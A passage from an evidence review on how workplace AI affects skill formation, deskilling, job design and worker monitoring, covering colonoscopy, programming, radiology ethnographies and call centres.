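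Employers may fill the time doctors save with more appointments. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that helped lead the five-institution study, reports that adopters saw slightly more patients, worth about $167 a month per clinician in extra revenue. That increase is too small to suggest that clinics had filled the saved time. If they did so later, doctors would spend less of the day writing and more of it with patients, but they might be no less tired.

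## Tests of skill when the AI is taken away

Most trials so far measured what workers achieve with AI's help. Those results are weak evidence of what workers could do alone, because a skilled worker and one who copied the answer can hand in the same result. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes this point about competitive programmers, some of whom use AI to supplement their practice while others use it instead of practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025. The patterns suggest that supervised contests without AI admit people who kept practising and exclude those who used AI instead.

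The direct way to test skill is to take the AI tool away, because performance with the tool can improve while skill without it declines. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and co-authors in which students with an AI tutor scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in a later exam without it. When the tutor gave hints instead of answers, the researchers detected no such deficit.

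Experts may lose a skill through disuse, while beginners may never gain it, and researchers need different comparisons to detect each problem. For experts, they can compare unaided work before and after a period of using AI. That comparison would be misleading for beginners, because most beginners improve with time. Suppose a trainee scores 20% on a test before she starts using AI and 50% a month later. If she would have reached 65% without AI, she scored 15 points lower because of the tool, but researchers could detect this only by comparing her with similar trainees who had no AI.

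### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless the doctor removes them. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen. Because of a separate trial, it was on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations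 at each centre after that, while doctors got used to the software. All 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

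However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of them. Luck may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if it had started with an unusually good three months.

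Detection with the AI on was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI may have made up for only about half of the skill that doctors had lost, or the patients or the pace of work may have changed in ways that reduced detection with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades, especially as the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, their attention had slipped, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

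### Follow-up studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial tested doctors after the AI was removed entirely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

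| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. The confidence interval excludes a proportional fall as large as the Polish one, though the Norwegian measure ignores small polyps. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Another possible reason for the difference is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

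The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI but kept no clear benefit after it was removed. Their average rate rose from 31.9% in the first phase to 36.3% in the last, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier record removes almost all of the gain. The trial also cannot show whether AI slowed their learning, because it had no group of similar doctors who trained without AI during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases.

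In Japan, Taishi Okumura and co-authors followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, and those with low initial rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for skills to change for other reasons. Sánchez's October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning found only one direct piece of evidence of deskilling, the Polish study. That study gives hospitals a reason to monitor unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI makes expert doctors worse.

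### Chats during software outages

The clearest sign of workers learning from AI comes from the GPT-3 tool that suggested replies to customer-service agents. The tool sometimes crashed for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test overloaded it, and almost all chats went without suggestions, up from the usual 30% to 40%. Agents did not choose when the outages happened, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use them to see how agents worked without the tool.

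During outages of the AI tool, agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had it. Agents who had used the tool for three months were faster during outages than before they had it, but those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. This is consistent with gradual learning. If agents had only depended on the tool, their chats should have returned to the old length whenever it failed.

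During outages, only agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely in their first month with it became faster. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no improvement, even after months of access. This fits the idea that agents learn by trying suggestions out. But agents chose how closely to follow the tool, and those who followed it may have been keener to improve anyway.

The size of the effect is doubtful. When the tool was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before. If the estimate for outages is right, agents were faster during outages than when the tool was working. More likely, the chats during outages happened to be easier, or the estimate is inaccurate because outages were rare. The researchers also had data only on the length of these chats, so they could not check whether agents had solved the customers' problems.

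### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All regularly used the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a package of Python code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

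The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without.) The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Participants were new to Trio, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

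The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails. Both groups enjoyed the work, but people without AI felt they had learned more, and people with AI found the tasks easier.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

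| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
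| Took AI's code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the assistant to understand Trio learned about as much as those without AI. The 86% figure comes from two people, so it is no evidence that learning with AI can be better than learning without it. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

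The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because the user spends less time working out what to ask, but they did not test this. The experiment also does not show whether experienced developers who supervise agents all day lose the ability to trace faults. Finding out would take repeated tests over months or years.

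### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian developers on GitHub with those in Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 people for four working days before the ban and four after it.

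Less experienced developers (those whose accounts dated from 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but resolved fewer reported problems.

Nobody gains much skill in two days, so the less experienced developers could probably already do this work, and ChatGPT had been hindering them. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it gave them answers with errors they could not spot, or distracted them. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. Later models make fewer mistakes, so this harm has probably shrunk. The effect faded within the week, and some Italians got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

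Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and found the opposite. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, with the largest drop among novices. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues count this as a fall in skill acquisition, but someone can use a new language by pasting in code from ChatGPT without learning it, as the Trio experiment showed.

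The longer period makes it less likely that a few unusual days before Easter drove the result, but it also gives other events more time to affect one country and not another. Neither study tested what developers knew, so the ban is better evidence about output than about skill.

### When using AI teaches a skill

Part of the difference between these results comes from what a worker can see in the tool's output. A suggested reply is a complete example of what a customer-service agent must write, so the agent can learn from it even if the tool gives no reasons. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look this time but not how to search a bowel. AI-written code contains the method, but a developer can paste it in without reading it, and then an explanation helps only if she asks for one.

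It also matters whether the worker still attempts the task. The customer-service agents wrote most of their own replies, and the developers who asked only about concepts still had to fix their own errors. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Those who asked may already have been weaker at puzzles. Still, this result and the one for the tutor that gave hints suggest that a tool for beginners should wait for them to try before it gives an answer.

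The Polish doctors don't fit this account well, because they kept doing the task unaided and their detection rate still fell. Either regular unaided practice is not enough to protect a skill, or something other than lost skill caused the decline.

### Skills that workers no longer need

A lost skill matters only if someone will need it later. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, doctors can pay more attention to exposing every part of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

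Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of examinations. With AI they find them in 33%, but once they rely on it, they find them in only 22% of examinations without it. Patients are still better off overall than if doctors had never used AI, as long as it is on in more than about 55% of examinations, because 0.55 × 33% + 0.45 × 22% is about 28%. If it is on in 99%, the lost skill barely lowers the overall detection rate. But the 33% would fall if doctors gradually stopped noticing polyps that the software misses.

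Van de Sande and colleagues also compare AI to autopilot, a less reassuring comparison than the calculator. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying, which they need when the automation fails. They also describe their own study as a source of hypotheses, not proof. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it, in routine work or simulations.

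Shen and Tamkin think remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less in programming, and they left questions about it out of their quiz. They consider finding faults in code essential for supervising AI, but this skill could also matter less if AI becomes better than people at checking its own code. Job advertisements can show which skills employers still ask for, but not which lost skills they would need in an emergency.

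Workers may also gain new skills in place of the old ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and writing down their tacit knowledge to guide it. These are self-reports, and nobody tested what the developers had learned.

The argument that old skills no longer matter is weakest for beginners. When an agent fails, an experienced developer who has stopped tracing faults can still draw on years of practice, but a junior developer who has always delegated the work cannot. Her employer may not notice while senior colleagues are there to help. Letting her struggle with errors slows her work now, and the benefit may come only years later, when she works for another firm.

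## Ethnographies and interviews in hospitals, software firms and writing

Researchers could use the chest X-ray experiment to calculate how much weight radiologists gave to an AI's prediction, but not to learn what radiologists thought when the prediction contradicted their own judgment. Ethnographers can come closer to finding this out because they sit beside people and hear them think aloud.

### When the AI disagrees

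Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers observed for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists also trained students, so they often explained their reasoning aloud.

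Three departments used AI tools to assess lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age. Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. In published tests, all three tools had performed about as well as radiologists. Radiologists in these departments first reached their own judgement and then looked at the AI's. The two differed in most cases, and the AI gave no reason for its judgement.

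| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the radiologist examines | CT scan, a long series of thin slices | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
| What the AI adds | A circle around a suspected nodule | A symbol on a suspicious spot | An age in years and months |
| Radiologists' uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, and often change the diagnosis | Glance at the spot and dismiss it | Look at the same images again and keep their own answer |

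Lung radiologists search for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer, among hundreds of healthy spots that look similar. When the AI circled a spot they had not noted, they enlarged it, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and compared earlier scans. When the AI marked three places that one radiologist had passed over, he checked them, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Radiologists felt surer of their conclusions after such checks, even when they overruled the AI.

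They also came to depend on this second look. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician and put the scan aside. After learning that the service was down, she went through the images several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. She may have been reluctant only because the tool sometimes caught what she missed, so her reluctance doesn't show that she had lost any skill.

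Breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, in under three minutes per case on average. The AI often marked harmless things, such as scars or calcium deposits that had not changed for years, and the radiologists had learned to ignore it. They gave the AI no more weight when it marked nothing. One said that a radiologist who was worried about an area could not call off a biopsy just because the software had classified it as normal.

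Ignoring the AI may sometimes have led to unnecessary tests. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of an area the AI had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images a week later and judged the area benign. But Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term data on patients' health, so they could not tell who was right, or whether any department's way of using AI led to better diagnoses.

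The bone-age radiologists were enthusiastic when their AI tool arrived. They normally compare an X-ray of a child's hand with textbook images one year apart, but the AI gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, which they could not have justified. One radiologist put a boy's bone age at eight or nine, and the AI put it at nearly ten. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Many of these disagreements probably mattered less than they seemed to, because in published tests the tool had matched radiologists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal.

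Lebovitz and colleagues write in their discussion that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either blindly ignored or blindly accepted the AI's results. But the cases they describe in detail are of radiologists disregarding its results.

### Why only the lung radiologists used it

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The lung radiologists thought the AI detected things they could not, while most breast radiologists thought it added little. The breast radiologists were also under extreme time pressure. Finally, doctors can investigate a disputed spot in many ways on a CT scan but have almost no way to do so on a single X-ray of a hand. Attitudes and seniority don't explain the difference, because radiologists in all three departments were open to new technology, and junior and senior staff used the tools in similar ways.

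The departments differed in all these respects at once, so the study cannot show how much each one mattered. Time pressure probably does not explain everything, since the lung radiologists also had heavy workloads and still made time to check.

An explanation from the AI might have helped the bone-age radiologists. The underlying technology could highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced its answer, but the hospital's version did not include this feature. Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations would make checking easier but would not guarantee that doctors took the time to do it.

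The AI slowed work in all three departments, even on simple cases. Lung radiologists spent the extra time exercising judgement, which made their work more demanding but arguably richer. For breast radiologists, the AI added another step to an overfull day. A hospital that bought the tools to save time might give radiologists less time per scan, and then even the lung radiologists might have to stop checking.

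Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using AI without questioning it is closer to automation than to augmentation. This is true of a doctor who accepts every result, because the software then makes the decision. It is not true of one who ignores every result, since she still makes all her own decisions and the software only adds a click to her work.

### What the software doesn't know

In *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) give another reason why radiologists reject an AI's findings. They interviewed and observed radiologists in hospitals and cancer screening centres for 18 months in 2019 and 2020. They were interested in two tools that detected abnormalities on chest X-rays and mammograms. At least eight of the radiologists had no AI tool, so the study also covers how radiologists read images without one.

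Something can look abnormal without being a sign of disease. Radiologists decide what it means by drawing on the patient's history, other clinical data and their experience of similar cases, none of which the tools could use. For example, a breast radiologist in the American hospital dismissed a mark because she had seen the same mass in images from a couple of years earlier. Some of this knowledge is tacit. Radiologists also point out different things for different purposes, such as reassuring a patient.

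Anichini and colleagues argue that judging whether the AI's findings are correct is work that is easily overlooked. Trials that compare the accuracy of doctors and machines leave it out, so a hospital that plans its staffing from such trials could underestimate how long a scan takes.

They also describe the gap between human and machine perception as intrinsic, but their evidence supports a narrower claim about tools from 2019 and 2020 that analyzed only images. A system that also had the patient's records would have much more of the context, but would still lack what doctors know and never write down.

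### More work without orders

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees and broad access to generative AI. Over eight months, Ye regularly watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across departments. The researchers call the study work in progress and described their results in *Harvard Business Review*. Ye also discussed them in an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school.

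Employees worked faster and did more, often without anyone asking them to. Ye describes three changes:

- People took on tasks that would once have belonged to a colleague, or that nobody would have attempted.
- Work filled time that used to serve as a break. People sent prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening, when an idea came to them.
- People kept several pieces of work going at once. They left AI running in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings, and some supervised several agents at the same time.

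The first change widened people's jobs, the second intensified their work, and the third did both and fragmented their attention. Ye was most surprised by the contrast between how people felt in the moment and how they felt overall. While prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. Looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off.

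Older theories of job design help explain both feelings. Suppose a designer who used to draw web pages and pass them to a programmer now builds them herself with a coding agent. She uses more skills and sees a piece of work through to the end, so her job scores higher on Hackman and Oldham's measures of skill variety and task identity. But she still has to do all her drawings, and she checks on the agent between meetings. In Karasek's terms, her demands and her latitude have both risen, which makes the job more "active".

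If her manager comes to expect a working page with every drawing, her workload stays high but she no longer chooses it, and the job moves towards "high strain". Ye warns of a cycle in which greater capability leads to more output, higher expectations and pressure to expand the job again. She adds that constant switching and too little rest can impair people's judgement and increase errors.

Nobody ordered the extra work, but people may not have felt free to refuse it, since an employee who sees colleagues doing more may worry about falling behind. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so a busy period at the company could explain some of the change. Evening work did not spread in this way in the trial of Copilot for office work, perhaps because that tool mostly helped people with work they already had, while coding agents make it easy to start something new.

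Ye and Ranganathan recommend that companies agree on limits to AI-assisted work. Teams could pause before a major decision to hear one counterargument, deal with non-urgent AI output in batches and set aside time to talk to each other. The study did not test these proposals.

### What one workplace can establish

A study of one workplace can establish that something happens, show how it happens, and correct a misleading statistic. In the American hospital, radiologists in all three departments clicked to open the AI's results, so a log of clicks would have counted all of them as users. The researchers had to watch the radiologists work to see that two of the departments hardly used the results.

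A study of one workplace cannot establish how common the pattern is. The 40 radiologists had the same employer and many had the same habits, so the researchers would have learned more from visiting a second hospital than from interviewing ten more colleagues. This hospital was also well funded and employed leading specialists. Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that hospitals with fewer resources would be more likely to use AI without questioning it.

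Comparing departments within one hospital rules out some explanations, such as differences in hospital management or national regulation. The study of the technology company has no such comparison, and Ye relied partly on employees' memories of how they had worked before AI. People may also behave differently when a researcher is watching. A radiologist, for example, might check the AI's marks more carefully than she would alone.

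### What firms wanted AI to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers many more workplaces in less depth. Between 2023 and 2025, their group at MIT conducted dozens of interviews at more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing, and met representatives of more than 50. Google helped fund the work. The interviewees were often managers, who can explain what a firm wanted from AI but are less reliable on how a job feels.

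Most of the firms were trying to solve one of three problems:

| Problem | Example | What the worker does with the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| "Bottleneck": simple but not quite routine tasks take up experts' time | AI drafts replies to patients' online messages | A doctor or nurse corrects the draft |
| "Cafeteria": one person has to gather knowledge from many specialists | AI drafts documents for the approval of a new drug | An expert judges whether the draft is right |
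| "Learning curve": beginners take a long time to become competent | AI answers shop assistants' questions about products | The assistant passes the answer on to the customer |

The cafeteria problem is named after employees who went to the cafeteria to find the right expert. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, staff had to collect information from many specialists before applying for a drug's approval. Preparing an application once took as long as 12 months after a clinical trial. The industry has cut this to about six months, and the company hoped AI would reduce it to three or four.

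Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on how much skill jobs required. The effect depends partly on the type of problem. Learning-curve tools let a beginner do work that used to take more experience, so the job needs less skill. The drug company's tool needs an expert user, because a beginner could not tell whether the AI had correctly predicted what the specialists would say. Similarly, an experienced doctor can check a drafted note quickly because she knows what a good one looks like.

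Cafeteria tools can also make work lonelier. A financial firm told the researchers it was worried about a fall in collaboration as AI use grew. Asking colleagues for help takes their time, but it is also how people get to know and learn from each other. The open-source maintainers with free access to Copilot also worked with fewer people.

Workers' freedom in using AI depended on how it was introduced. A large American insurer set up a secure chatbot within weeks in spring 2023, gave employees a ten-minute tutorial and let them work out what to use it for, which thousands did. The same firm collected more than 300 proposals for larger AI projects that year, about 30 of which went into use. By the end of the study, many companies also had AI features inside software they already owned, and workers had no say in whether to adopt those.

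The freedom to experiment could also let people take on a wider range of tasks. At one manufacturer, a mechanical engineer had tried to learn to program electronics from online forums, where people were rude to him. With an AI coding tool, he could ask as many questions as he liked, and he built the electronics for his prototypes himself. An engineering director at another company used AI to write the routine software tests he dreaded and to build parts of an app outside his speciality. Firms chose to tell both success stories, and neither measures how much the men learned.

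### From doing to supervising

Across these industries, people spent less time carrying out tasks and more time supervising them. Armstrong and Shah compare this to a machinist who once cut metal by hand and now watches a computer-controlled mill. Supervisory control has long been used in aviation and power stations but is fairly new in law and medicine.

Such jobs vary greatly. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace do intense work that many people consider interesting and well paid. Workers who watch automated machines in factories are often paid less, and employers find these jobs harder to fill. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar split with generative AI, between tedious checking of its output and skilled work on the problems it can't handle.

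The effect of an AI tool on a reviewer's work depends heavily on which cases reach her. Suppose a tool searches a company's contracts for a type of clause and returns 400 matches, four of them wrong. If a lawyer has to confirm all 400, she reads 99 correct matches for every mistake, and her attention is likely to drift. If the tool can send her only the 20 least certain matches, she spends her time on difficult questions of interpretation. The second job is better, but checking only those 20 is safe only if they include all four mistakes.

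Supervisors' careless checking can also go unnoticed, so Armstrong and Shah suggest random extra checks like those that keep airport security staff attentive. They also want firms to measure supervisors' mental workload and whether they understand what the system is doing, because people may leave a good job if the workload is too high or they can't trust the tool.

Armstrong and Shah saw agents as a small step from earlier office software that clicked through routine tasks and passed exceptions to a person. They expected supervising agents to demand more of people, because agents also take on tasks that nobody can specify step by step. But they finished their interviews in 2025, and the step is no longer small for programming at firms such as the one with the doubling order, where AI now writes most of the code.

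More recent interviews suggest larger changes. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They reported few layoffs but less hiring. If firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will do the tasks through which today's supervisors learned to recognise mistakes. However, Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most companies.

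### Correcting drafts and passing as human

People who write with AI can also end up supervising it, as developers do when they check an agent's code. A translator who corrects a machine's draft has to compare it with the original, because a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. At one life-sciences company in the MIT study, marketing staff could enter a short product description and get back emails and social media posts in several tones. Their work shifted from writing each message to choosing and correcting drafts.

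Some workers put effort into hiding their use of AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of workers' own accounts, describes a person who had moved from manual labour into administration and edited AI-written reports before sending them to colleagues. Workers learned to spot phrases typical of AI and inserted mistakes so that the text would pass as human-written. This takes some skill, but it doesn't help the reader, and the added mistakes make the text worse.

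Suspecting that a colleague uses AI can also change how people write to them. One worker, who suspected that a colleague was pasting their messages straight into a chatbot, wrote to her as if prompting the AI directly. This meant making requests very clear and specific, and the worker wondered why the colleague was needed as an intermediary. If such suspicions spread, people may get less recognition for writing well, whether or not they use AI.

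Automatic meeting notes create another task, because someone has to check them. A project lead at a software company said that note-taking tools had changed who came to meetings, and that the AI could fail to record who had agreed to do what. *The Fabricated Front* points out that when fewer people attend, fewer can correct the AI's account. Those who do attend may therefore have to check the notes for everyone else.

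This extra work may not be shared equally. Husler, in *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women* (2026), reports on two workshops that a research centre at the University of Notre Dame held with professionals that July. The centre's researchers concluded that AI creates new, often unnoticed work, and that middle managers and women do more than their share of it. Workshops can reveal such an imbalance, but measuring it would require records of who does the checking and correcting.

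Workers may also reveal more to an AI tool than they intend. At a large retailer in the MIT study, shop assistants had an app for questions about stock and products. Some asked it about their insecurities at work or tensions in their team, which its developers had not expected. Armstrong and Shah describe these questions as feedback that managers might never otherwise have received, but workers who thought the conversations were private might consider it surveillance for managers to see them.

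## Evidence on AI monitoring of workers

Software that assists workers can also monitor them, because it usually needs data about their work. For example, software that suggests replies to a customer service agent must read the agent's conversations with customers, and an employer can use the same text to score the agent.

Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, told Isaacs that companies require agents to use their tools, monitor the agents constantly and feed the resulting data into the AI systems (*Angry callers, complex calls*, 2026).

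### From one call to a ranking

In a hypothetical example, a customer phones her bank about a fee she doesn't understand. At each step, the bank's software can help the agent and also give the manager data about the agent.

| What the software does | Help for the agent | Data for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the call into text | She can scroll back to an account number | A searchable copy of everything she said |
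| Rates the mood of the conversation | A warning that the customer is getting annoyed | A "positive" or "negative" mark on the call |
| Checks for required phrases | A reminder to read out the terms of the account | A count of the phrases she missed |
| Suggests how to speak | A prompt to slow down or show sympathy | A record of how often she needed prompting |
| Combines the scores | A comparison with her own results last month | A ranking of the whole team |

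Suppose an agent explains a fee correctly, but the customer hangs up still angry with the bank. The software marks the call as negative, and the agent drops two places in the ranking. A supervisor would have to listen to the call, not just look at the ranking, to know that the agent did nothing wrong.

*Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes contact-centre software that employers could already buy in 2023. The products analyse agents' phrases, rate their "empathy" from their tone of voice, tell them during a call how to speak, and show rankings on wall screens. Christl worked mainly from vendors' technical documents, which describe what the software can do. It remains unclear how employers in Europe use it.

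The largest change is that employers can check far more calls. According to CX Today's *The Algorithm Never Blinks*, AI can analyse every customer interaction instead of the usual sample of 1% to 3%.

### Discipline or development

American call centres have used several kinds of AI since the mid-2010s. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023) lists chatbots and voicebots that deal with customers, software for back-office tasks, and tools for monitoring, coaching, training and scheduling. In a union statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Salaam names three products, Cogito, CallMiner and XSell HiPER. Their makers claim that they measure tone, pace and how closely agents follow their scripts. The products also coach agents while alerting managers.

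The most detailed survey of how monitoring relates to stress predates many of these tools. In December 2017, Virginia Doellgast and Sean O'Brady surveyed 2,100 call-centre workers represented by the Communications Workers of America. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports that about 70% of the workers thought their employer used monitoring data mainly to discipline them, and only about 30% agreed that it helped them develop their skills.

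Stress was highest among workers who reported heavy electronic monitoring, frequent formal discipline and unreasonable targets. Of the workers with high personal stress, 70% had to follow company scripts word for word or with only slight changes, compared with 47% of those with low stress. Karasek called this combination of high demands and little latitude "high strain". The company with the least stress gave more training and relied less on discipline, but its workers were also less afraid of losing their jobs, which could explain part of the difference.

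These are correlations, and causation could partly run in the opposite direction. A struggling worker will probably receive more discipline and feel more stress, whatever her employer does with the data. The union emailed the survey to its members, and only about 5% of the workers it represented at these employers replied, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, earlier studies that Doellgast and O'Brady review found the same pattern. In one, call-centre workers reported less depression, anxiety and exhaustion when employers used monitoring to help them develop. In another, monitoring was less strongly linked to strain where supervisors were more supportive. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, add that unions can reduce emotional exhaustion by pressing for fair monitoring that develops skills.

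Newer evidence on AI itself is less detailed. According to CWA, most of the nearly 3,000 call-centre members who took part in a 2023 survey felt that AI tools had sped up their work, expanded monitoring and discipline, and increased stress. Monitoring may not be the only cause of that stress. O'Brady told Isaacs that chatbots now handle the simple requests, which leaves agents with complicated calls from customers who are already frustrated. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes a Korean survey in which 63.1% of call-centre workers had dealt with customers' complaints about their employer's AI systems. Workers who blame "AI" for their stress could therefore mean the software that scores them, the chatbots that frustrate their callers, or both.

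Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that some employers used AI assessments of calls only for coaching, while others put them directly into performance evaluations. Workers who were coached with the assessments could judge which suggestions made sense for their own calls. When the assessments were used in evaluations, much of the context disappeared and the results seemed more arbitrary.

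### Working to the clock in Britain and Greece

Interviews show how scores affect a working day. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) spoke to 22 workers in the UK and 12 in Greece in 2022 and early 2023. The interviewees worked for the telecoms company BT or for Teleperformance, a large outsourcing firm, mostly in customer service.

Much of the pressure came from timing. BT measured how long advisers spoke to each customer, how long they took to finish the paperwork, and how closely they kept to their schedule. One adviser said his schedule score fell if he was a minute late because a customer had kept him on the line. Another BT worker described an older colleague who listened to the whole problem before starting to solve it. His cases took too long, and he eventually lost his job.

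Agents thought their experience should have counted for more. A BT adviser who knew nearly all the procedures still had to follow the scripts, which made his calls longer even though he had targets for shortening them. At Teleperformance in Greece, managers compiled league tables, and one worker said the constant comparison made people compete instead of feeling like a team. Her colleague said agents were there to "please the system" rather than to help the caller.

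Some workers evaded the monitoring by turning cameras away or putting something heavy on the keyboard so that the computer seemed to be in use. This gave them back a little autonomy but made the data less accurate.

Dencik and colleagues argue that the workers could "see through" the technology. The workers objected to the surveillance, but attributed it to managers, company culture and a business model based on low costs. This fits the American finding that stress depends partly on what employers do with the data. The researchers found many of the BT workers through their union and others through friends of earlier interviewees, so the group may have been unusually critical. The interviews also took place before most call centres could have adopted tools based on recent language models.

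### An assistant that needs correcting

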